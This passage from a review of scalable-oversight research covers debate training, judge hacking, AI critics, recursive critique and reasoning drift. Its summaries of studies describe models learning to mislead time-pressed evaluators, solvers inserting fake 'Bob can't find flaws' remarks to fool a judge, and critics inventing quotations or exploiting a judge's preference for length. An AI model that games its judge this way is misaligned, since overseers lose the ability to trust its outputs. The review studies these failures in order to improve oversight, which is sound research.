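The digit game is the exception, but each extra turn in it showed the judge another pixel, which neither debater could fake. Judges also did better with six random pixels than with four. Going from four pixels to six, debate's advantage over random pixels grew from 11.5 to 15 points when the liar did not have to commit to one lie, and shrank from 37 to 29.5 points when the liar did.

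In the other two experiments, later turns mostly added argument about evidence already presented. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a single independent critique is enough for labelling answers and uses fewer resources. They don't extend this conclusion to training, and Kenton and colleagues likewise suggest that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to attack their opponents' earlier claims.

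## What happens when models are trained to win arguments

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, even the critics that helped weaker judges had not been trained to win arguments. Such training is a harder test of whether more argument leads to truth, because it reinforces whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers that end with "as any expert can confirm" and 10% of all other wrong answers. If 1% of wrong answers end that way before training, the judge accepts 10.8% of wrong answers overall, and a test at that point would barely detect the weakness. But a wrong answer with the phrase gets nine times as much reward on average as one without it, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer ends with it, the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers, even though the judge hasn't changed.

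Tricks like this also carry over easily from one question to the next. In their 2026 study at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of their mathematics problems. A model that learned from true answers then did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised, while a model that learned from a judge's verdicts had a smaller gap between its rewards on old and new problems. The researchers suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on all sorts of questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem.

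### Persuading evaluators who are short of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training models without an opponent affected human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. A reward model supplied the reward for the story task. The programming reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

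People then assessed answers from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model based on earlier debate judges | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
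| Stories, reward model based on general preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become lazier.

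The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading it. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests for that problem, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less.

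Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this result. The reward model was never given the story, so it couldn't reward correctness. The model in training received only the opening of each story, which in about 87% of cases was too little to answer the question. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so the way to earn more reward was to sound convincing. When they gave both models the full stories, used a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering, accuracy rose above 70% and the reward hacking disappeared.

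That rerun covered one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators. The original researchers replied that many developers cut long texts, and that they had deliberately hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check it. The critics seem right that we can't use the figures for stories to judge how much ordinary training misleads people. But the study shows what a model learns when its reward can't depend on the truth. The criticism applies less to the programming result, although the researchers cut off about a third of the problem descriptions there too.

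### Self-play on hidden stories

The story model had no opponent, and nobody checked its quotations. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) added an opponent and quotation checks. They used the same set of stories, hid them from the judge, and assigned each debater an answer to defend.

The debater was a model with 8 billion parameters. At each of its turns it wrote two speeches, and the researchers continued the debate to the end from each one to see how confident the judge was in the debater's side. Training then made the more successful speech more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had adjusted to match human verdicts, partly because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

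After training, the debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). A consultant trained in a similar way became more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate. The debaters' rewards were computed without the true answers, so the debate result is direct evidence that training debaters to win can also make the judge more accurate.

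Over the course of training, the debater came to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant came to quote 70% fewer. By the end, 98% of what the consultant quoted in its second speech was already in its first. The debater's improvement carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultant's did, which suggests that the consultant had partly learned the quirks of the judge it was trained with.

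Refutation, the mechanism that Irving and colleagues had relied on in 2018, contributed little.

| What the judge read | Average accuracy over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate kept most of its advantage over a single consultant when neither side saw the other's argument. The judge was as accurate after one round, when nobody could reply, as after two. The trained debaters helped mainly by showing the judge more of the hidden story. The judge was a more capable model than the debaters and lacked only the text, so the experiment gives little evidence about judges who can't follow the reasoning.

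### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

In the self-play runs by Kenton and colleagues, a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was both solver and critic on competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. These runs had no information gap. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

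The researchers compared debate, in which Alice solved a problem and Bob critiqued the solution, with two other training methods. In one, the same judge read Alice's solution without a critique. The other was training on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

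Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge instead of true answers, a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues put the chance that debate really had the higher peak at 99.9%, but they admit this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

After accuracy peaked, it fell in training without a critic, even as the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak through many more training steps. This is the more important result, because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

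To follow the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth. With TP and FP for right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN for wrong and right answers it rejects,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.73. If it later accepts all 75 right answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones, the solver's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95, but MCC falls to 0.40. This pattern of reward hacking appeared in the runs without a critic. In debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer.

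Some of this stability may reflect slower learning, because debate needed a learning rate four times lower and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But the solver's behaviour also differed between the two kinds of training.

Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. In one problem, a secretary receives nine letters in order during the day and always types the one on top of the pile. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice's solution assumed that letter 9 had not yet arrived and that the secretary would type it first, which gives 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or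 may type some older letters before it arrives, and the right answer is 704. The solution went on for paragraphs with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the judge accepted it. Over the training run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a real Bob, Alice didn't develop these habits, although she still took shortcuts. In one debate, Bob pointed out in under 100 words that her minimum depended on a value the quantities in the problem could never take, and the judge ruled against her. Bob also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded, because the reward had overridden the instruction.

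Training also overrode an instruction to deceive. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and she reached about the same peak accuracy. Being right was evidently the easier way to win. The same thing happened without a critic, so the result is evidence about mathematics and this judge more than about debate. A learned habit of deceiving might also be much harder to train away than an instruction to deceive.

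Two further experiments used solutions from a fixed model to test what limited Bob, the critic. He learned to classify the solutions well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob could therefore identify the correct verdict more easily than he could convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

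Remedies simpler than training a critic failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy fell quickly after the peak. In preliminary runs, using a critic that never learned worked no better than having no critic.

### Longer critiques and an extra reply

The stable results depended on keeping critiques short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, backed by a penalty for going over, prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

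This is strong evidence against the idea that more words help a judge find the truth. Longer critiques helped Bob whether Alice was right or wrong, so the judge could not use a critique's length to tell whether her answer was correct.

An extra round nevertheless helped when the judge was weaker. The researchers took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They then let Alice reply to Bob's critique, also under a word limit. With the reply, the judge stayed more reliable and Alice's first solutions became more accurate. Three turns with the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as two turns with the ordinary judge. The reply made no difference for the ordinary judge.

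Both findings can hold because unlimited critique length gave one side more room to use a trick that worked regardless of the truth, while the extra round gave the other side a chance to answer. In front of the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said that she had misread the problem. Alice's objection may help a judge notice false claims it would otherwise have missed. The ordinary judge already worked through the solution step by step, so Alice had less to correct.

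The transcripts partly support this explanation. When Alice could reply, the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics. But Alice also replied in capital letters and made various accusations against Bob, so some of the benefit may have come from each debater's loudness offsetting the other's. Kenton and colleagues say neither player behaved as they would have hoped.

The 150-word limit that keeps Bob from overwhelming the judge may also keep him from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limit, he became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy held up. A stronger judge might be able to handle longer critiques, but no one has shown how much stronger it would have to be.

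### Better answers from a judge that critics fool

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic in much the same way, also on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. It called nearly every solution inadequate, in harsh and emotive language. In a version with four turns, it sometimes approved the solution at first, then condemned it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

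Answers improved while verdicts got worse because training compares answers to the same problem with each other. Suppose that half the attempts at a problem are right, and that a hostile critic has left the judge accepting only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects 80% of right solutions. But a right solution still gets an average reward of 0.20, above the group average of 0.125, so the algorithm still makes right solutions more likely. The training signal disappears only if the critic gets right and wrong solutions rejected at the same rate.

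A solver that fools the judge is therefore more dangerous than a critic that fools the judge, at least for the quality of the answers. If the solver's tricks make wrong answers score as well as right ones, training no longer favours right answers. A critic's tricks lower the score of every answer but may leave their ranking unchanged. Even then, the critiques are worthless to someone who wants to read the debate itself.

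Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve most of their easier problems, so they restricted its private reasoning to leave room for improvement. The critic had the last word in the basic version of both experiments, so having the last word can't fully explain the difference. The word limit and the more capable judge at Google DeepMind probably also helped. Wells and colleagues reported runs from only one random seed.

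Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training without changing any model. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, had a weaker judge score the pairs, and calculated which solutions would win if each side picked the best of several drafts. On programming problems and formal proofs, picking the judge's favourite solution without a critic lowered accuracy. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but letting the critic pick its most damaging critique helped almost no further. A reply from the solver gave an additional benefit on programs and visual puzzles but hurt on proofs.

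This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that a critic has to learn alongside the solver. The results probably differ because the solver was optimized less in the selection experiment. Choosing among ten or twenty drafts brings out only tactics that a model already uses, and an ordinary critic can handle those. Over a long training run, a solver can learn what a fixed critic misses. This explanation still needs a direct test, since the selection experiment covered only 28 problems and Google DeepMind's runs with fixed critics were preliminary.

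### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

If judge hacking depends on how much more capable the model is than its judge, it will get worse with every generation of models. If it depends mainly on how good the judge is, developers can limit it by finding a reliable judge and continuing to use it. Google DeepMind's experiment with a weakened judge can't separate these possibilities, because weakening a judge also widens the gap between the judge and the model.

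In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate them by training two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against several judges on school mathematics, without a critic. Wang set each threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start, then tracked how many wrong answers the judge accepted later. The table shows results for the smaller model.

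| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | After 100–150 steps | Model's accuracy at the start and at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% to 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 33% to 30% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 33% to 21% |

Within each family of models, training fooled the larger judge less deeply. Across families, size was a poor predictor, as the last three rows show. How often a judge scored a right answer above a wrong one before training began was a better predictor. The more often it did so, the less deeply training fooled it (correlation −0.69 over all 12 combinations of model and judge).

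One comparison helps separate the two explanations. A judge with 3 billion parameters was six times as large as the 0.5-billion model in training, while a judge with 7 billion was only about five times as large as the 1.5-billion model. If the size gap set the pace of decline, the first judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers should have fallen no faster than the second's. Instead, it halved after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the second judge.

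This favours the explanation based on the judge's own quality, but Wang concedes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the explanations formally. A more serious limit for scalable oversight is that nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged. The one smaller judge solved about as many problems as the model did, so the experiment barely tests oversight by a clearly weaker supervisor.

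The fooled judges mostly accepted confident solutions that contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. These judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, unlike the ordinary judge at Google DeepMind. The model's average accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12 combinations. Training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that model's weaker results were due to the judge's reward.

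Wang also tried to use a judge's scores before training to predict how badly a model would fool it. On three new judges, the most promising measure did no better than simply checking how well the judge ranked right answers above wrong ones. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes a narrower approach. It starts from known hacking patterns and identifies which ones a model exploits when trained against a particular judge. Developers could use this to screen judges in advance. For debate, they would also have to screen for critics' tricks, since a judge that rejects a confident wrong solution may still accept a long critique of a right one.

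## Experiments on decomposition and AI-assisted evaluation

Researchers have tested amplification and recursive reward modelling much less than debate. Most experiments test one part of a proposal, such as whether a critic helps a person find flaws, and few go beyond a single level. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate against recursive reward modelling for AI agents in real use. Amplification and recursive reward modelling both rely on multiple levels, so the most useful experiments measure accuracy before and after adding a level.

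### Splitting by a fixed program

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained models by amplification on five algorithmic tasks. One task uses a table with 64 entries, each giving the next entry to visit. The model has to find the entry reached after a given number of moves, such as 40. It can split the problem into finding where 20 moves lead and then where 20 more lead from there. Repeated splitting reduces any question of up to 63 moves to single look-ups in the table.

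A short program split every question and combined the answers, and the look-ups always returned the true entry. The model was not given correct answers to the longer questions, but it learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model that was. The training loop can therefore work without those answers, at least when every split is valid.

Accuracy fell slightly with each added level. The program limited the damage by returning a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent. Few real questions allow such a check, and it can't detect that a subquestion was left out.

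### People who each see one step

The research organisation Ought studied factored cognition, which means splitting a task among people who each see only a fragment of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked whether people working this way could tell true claims about a film review from false ones.

An expert read the whole review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a case for the claim out of subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge then saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

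| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims in between, about four steps in all | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given 51% accuracy, so 69% is a modest success. Most of the gain came from the quotations. Ought acknowledges that the increase from 65% to 69% is too small to show that subclaims helped. Ought also chose its rules for combining people's estimates after seeing the results, with a different rule for each depth. For the deepest arguments, the rule used roughly the estimate of the most sceptical judge of each step. Two other rules gave 59% and 55% accuracy on the same arguments.

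Some mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. Clues to their age, such as a college graduate in the group, were scattered through the review, so the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation.

In another case the mistake was in the last step. The subclaims covered a film's criticism of Chinese Communism and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had reached the world, but the reviewer was actually glad about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, which can't show that evidence is missing. Ought looked more closely at nine false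 claims that judges had accepted and found that missing evidence had contributed to eight of these errors.

Ought suggested letting the second expert reply in their own words and using larger trees with simpler steps. Both seem sensible, but larger trees also give each judge less of the context.

### How a dance becomes a marriage proposal

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition on a much larger task. Their OpenAI system cut a novel into about 200 passages and summarised each one. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People wrote or compared summaries at each level to train the model. The method is a simple form of both amplification and recursive reward modelling, because the model's lower-level summaries help people assess the higher-level ones.

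In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The model had only the passage and some summaries of earlier ones, and it wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage".

Wu and colleagues describe this mistake only at the lowest level, but their checking rules would have allowed it into higher-level summaries. People checked each of those against the summaries below it, not against the book, so a summary at the next level would have counted as accurate if it repeated the marriage proposal and as wrong if it correctly mentioned a dance. Each level also shortened the text to between a fifth and a tenth of its length, keeping the most important events. A dance would probably have been dropped after a level or two, but a marriage proposal is important enough to keep.

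True information can disappear in the same way. If a novel conveys growing resentment through dozens of small details, each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, and the final summary then misses the theme. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

To test the finished system, two people read each of 40 newly published books and rated summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries, but on average its summaries were much worse than human-written ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors, so people could approve the work at every level and still end up with a poor result.

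Training at the higher levels was disappointing too. A model trained on all levels did no better than one trained only on the opening passages of each book and the first summary combining them. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than its predecessor, and Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out a bug. Leike and colleagues had left open in 2018 whether a helper's mistakes would cause larger mistakes further up. Wu and colleagues found that poor work at lower levels also made the human feedback above it less reliable, since people agreed less about which of two summaries was better when the lower-level summaries were less coherent.

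The method still had advantages. A person took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. A person who doubted a statement could also trace it down the tree to the original passage. Wu and colleagues would have liked people and models to consult the book at every level, but their models could read only about 1,500 words at a time.

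Telling the model at each level how its output would be used also helped. In a small test, the researchers repeated a question about the book at every step and asked for an answer or any relevant information. The final text correctly answered 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 for an ordinary summary. An event that looks minor within one passage may answer the question, and a model given the question can keep that event in its summary.

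### When the model does the splitting

A fixed rule divided the novels. In newer experiments a model divides the task itself, as Leike and colleagues hoped helpers eventually would.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-assisted decomposition on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. A Gemini model split each question into subtasks and filled in answers where its confidence was high. People could edit these answers and did the remaining subtasks themselves. The researchers took the most common answer among three people.

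| Questions | People without help | People with subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those that Gemini alone gets wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Accuracy rose by two points overall but fell by more than 14 points on the questions where oversight matters most. People corrected a Gemini error on about 13% of all questions when they worked alone and on about 8% when they had the subtasks. In one set of unsafe plans, they recognised 84.9% with subtasks, compared with 89.7% without them. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the assistance caused the differences.

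A likely reason is that people had little left to do. On one set of factual questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. This is a poor imitation of amplification, in which a person decides what to ask. But it is probably close to what would happen in practice, because a developer who wants to save human time will let the model fill in whatever it can.

A model can do far worse when it delegates to copies of itself. In *DAR* (2026), a model working on rule-based problems could divide the work among up to 50 calls to itself. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 69% to 11% on a set of numerical problems and from 86% to 13% on problems about airlines. On yes-or-no problems it barely changed, from 70% to 68%, and another model improved from 59% to 70%. Losses as large as GPT-5.1's are probably due in part to the particular software, so they are weak evidence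 against decomposition in general. But they show that Christiano and colleagues' minimal requirement, that several copies do at least slightly better than one, can fail badly.

Another approach leaves the task whole and has a reward model score each step of the finished reasoning. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics and code. A checker can often verify the answers to individual steps in those fields, but often can't in open-ended work.

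### Critics that help people find flaws

Recursive reward modelling needs helpers that make people better evaluators, and the evidence that this is possible is stronger. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries of short texts. For example, one summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game.

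To test whether critiques helped, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other people then looked for problems, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. With help, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, up from 27% alone but still less than half. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged about the same share of the resulting criticisms valid in both cases (73% alone and 71% with help), so the help didn't simply produce more complaints.

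Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models recognise flaws that they don't state. They chose between two answers to the same question, using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw or its written critiques, after people had judged how serious each critique was. On summaries, choosing by the model's estimates gave better answers than choosing by its critiques, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The result was the same for a logic task but the reverse for addition and reading comprehension.

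Part of the gap may come from the model using indirect cues, rather than from hidden knowledge about flaws. For example, it might recognise the style of a careless writer and give the summary a low score without noticing anything wrong in it. Either way, the model is better at grading than at helping a person, because someone who simply trusts its score, without a reason they can check, isn't supervising it.

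In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had programmers insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a language model called CriticGPT to critique the code, using people's ratings of its critiques. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

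CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted comments and less often added new ones. The resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviews people wrote unaided. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by filtering CriticGPT's claims, which works only for claims a person can check. These reviewers could run the code, but someone assessing a research plan often can't test it that way.

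McAleese and colleagues then ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training examples that one person had rated flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second reviewers lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The comparison slightly overstates the critic's skill, because the 24% covers only answers it had picked out and some reviewers may have believed an invented problem. But most of the examples did not involve code, so the skill carried over to new kinds of task.

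In these studies, people planted some of the flaws to mislead reviewers, but the researchers trained the critics to be helpful. In debate training, by contrast, a critic was rewarded for defeating a solver. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions another encouraging result from 2022, in which people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone, but notes that the benefits of such teams depend heavily on the task. The study by Shi and colleagues is a reason to measure separately how well people do when the model is wrong.

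### Critiques of critiques

If checking is easier than doing, then checking a critique should be easier than writing one, and checking a critique of a critique should be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, which makes theirs the most informative experiment on depth.

A first-level critic reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, compares them and gives its own answer. A second-level critic also reads two of these critiques before answering, and a third-level critic reads two second-level critiques as well.

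When people did all the work, accuracy rose at every level. On mathematics questions, it went from 66% for the first answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels. On English reading questions, it went from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67%. Because higher levels use more people, the researchers also compared them with majority votes at lower levels that took the same total effort. The best of these votes reached 91% in mathematics and 63% in English. The third level's advantage over voting was therefore three or four percentage points, or two to three questions out of 64.

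The results differed when people judged AI models on questions the models answered better than the people did. The table shows averages over four combinations of two models and two subjects.

| What the person read | Person's accuracy | Accuracy of the AI's latest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 39.1% | None |
| AI answers | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| AI answers and critiques | 64.5% | 59.2% |
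| The same, plus critiques of the critiques | 64.1% | 61.9% |

The first level raised people's accuracy in all four combinations, the second in three and the third in one. Overall, the third level left them with one fewer correct answer out of 256. The AI's accuracy kept rising, so their lead over it shrank from about five points to two. Wen, Lou and colleagues conclude that recursive critique makes human oversight of AI effective. Their results are good evidence that the first level helps, weak evidence that the second does, and no evidence that the third does.

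Models that critiqued their own answers and critiques gained little or nothing from extra levels, because the extra levels mostly passed on whatever the level below agreed about, including shared mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B's critiques, for example, were right 98% of the time when both answers it read were right and 1% of the time when both were wrong. When only one answer was right, its critiques were right 56% of the time, hardly better than picking one of the two at random, and 52% of the time at the third level.

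*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure. Six models reviewed their own first verdicts, and nearly all combinations of model and prompt did worse after the review. The drop was tiny for GPT-4o but larger for some smaller models, partly because the longer task caused formatting errors. All these models are old now, and a stronger model may be better at telling a good critique from a bad one. Wen, Lou and colleagues also suggest training models specifically to spot critical errors.

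### Links tested and links assumed

Both proposals are chains, and a chain can fail at any link. The evidence for the separate links is uneven.

| Link | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model can learn from combined subanswers without an answer key | Algorithmic tasks | It works when a program does the splitting |
| Splitting a real task preserves correctness | Film reviews, novels, safety questions | Small gains at best, with lost context and more deference to the model |
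| A helper makes a person a better evaluator | Summaries, code | People find more real flaws, but accept some invented ones |
| Better evaluation trains a better model | Hardly tested with critics | McAleese and colleagues assume it because a test would cost too much |
| A helper trained this way improves the evaluation of the next one | Book summaries | Training at higher levels brought no clear gain |
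| Errors stay small over many levels | Up to three levels of critique | With people judging AI, gains stop after the second |

The fifth link, using one trained helper to train the next, makes recursive reward modelling recursive. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues proposed training critics that help to train other critics. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues called their critic only the first step and didn't know whether critiques could support further steps. The critique chains from 2025 have more levels, but no level was trained on feedback improved by the level below. To test the link directly, researchers could train one helper, use it to train a second on a harder task, and then use questions with an answer key to compare the second with a model trained on unaided human feedback.

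## When longer reasoning or discussion moves away from the answer

Argumentative drift is movement away from a correct answer as reasoning or discussion goes on. It can happen even when nobody is trying to win an argument, such as when a model thinks alone or when colleagues discussing a problem all want the right answer. Drift could affect all three oversight proposals, because judges often reason before they give verdicts, and amplification needs several copies of a model to do better than one.

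Psychologists who study groups have an explanation that may also apply to models. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis distinguished matters of judgement from problems where a member who has the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. For this, the group needs enough information and a shared system of reasoning, such as arithmetic. The members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right needs the ability, time and will to explain it. On such problems, one correct member can be enough to persuade the whole group. On other questions, discussion tends to move a group towards what most of its members already thought.

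### One model reasoning for longer

Longer reasoning has brought large gains. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin et al., 2025) attributes much of the recent progress in models' reasoning to the extra computation they use while answering. Models that reason at length have proved research-level theorems, and programs such as Lean have checked some of the proofs step by step.

Only some of that computation makes an argument longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending one line of reasoning, writing many complete answers and choosing among them, and searching over partial answers. With a proof checker, most attempts can drift harmlessly because the checker rejects invalid proofs. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof.

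In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which a single line of reasoning gets worse as it gets longer. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so they wrote new tasks. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads up to five irrelevant number puzzles or pieces of computer code, and has to say how many fruits it has, which is always two.

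They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They told models how much to think, and they also let models think freely, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length.

| Task and model | Accuracy when told to think more | Accuracy from shortest to longest free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, number puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% to 85–90% | About the same fall |
| Counting, number puzzles, DeepSeek R1 | No clear change | 70% to 30% with five puzzles |
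| Counting, computer code, Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% to about 80% | A smaller fall |
| Counting, computer code, o3 | Rises | Mixed |
| Logic grids, Claude Opus 4 | Rises, falls, then recovers | Falls |

Comparing answers whose length the model chose is the weaker test, because a model may write more when it is already struggling. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers used 225% more text than right ones and changed approach far more often, apparently because models gave up on lines of reasoning too early. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% may also reflect the model writing more when it was struggling, since telling it to think more did not cause a similar fall. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting tasks is better evidence that longer thinking itself does harm.

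The written reasoning shows how the harm happens. Models noticed the irrelevant material, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the irrelevant material. They also misapplied learned solutions. When a question mentioned the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were, models recognised a famous puzzle and began to solve it. When Claude Opus 4 had to predict students' grades from their habits, longer thinking shifted its attention from hours of study, the best predictor, to sleep and stress. Showing the model a few students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

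*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures drift within a single run by asking for an answer at many points. Six models' final accuracy was between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points below their peak. Some of that gap is an artefact, because the peak was picked in hindsight and random fluctuation alone would put it above the final accuracy. Most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged, so a good deal of late reasoning is wasted but harmless.

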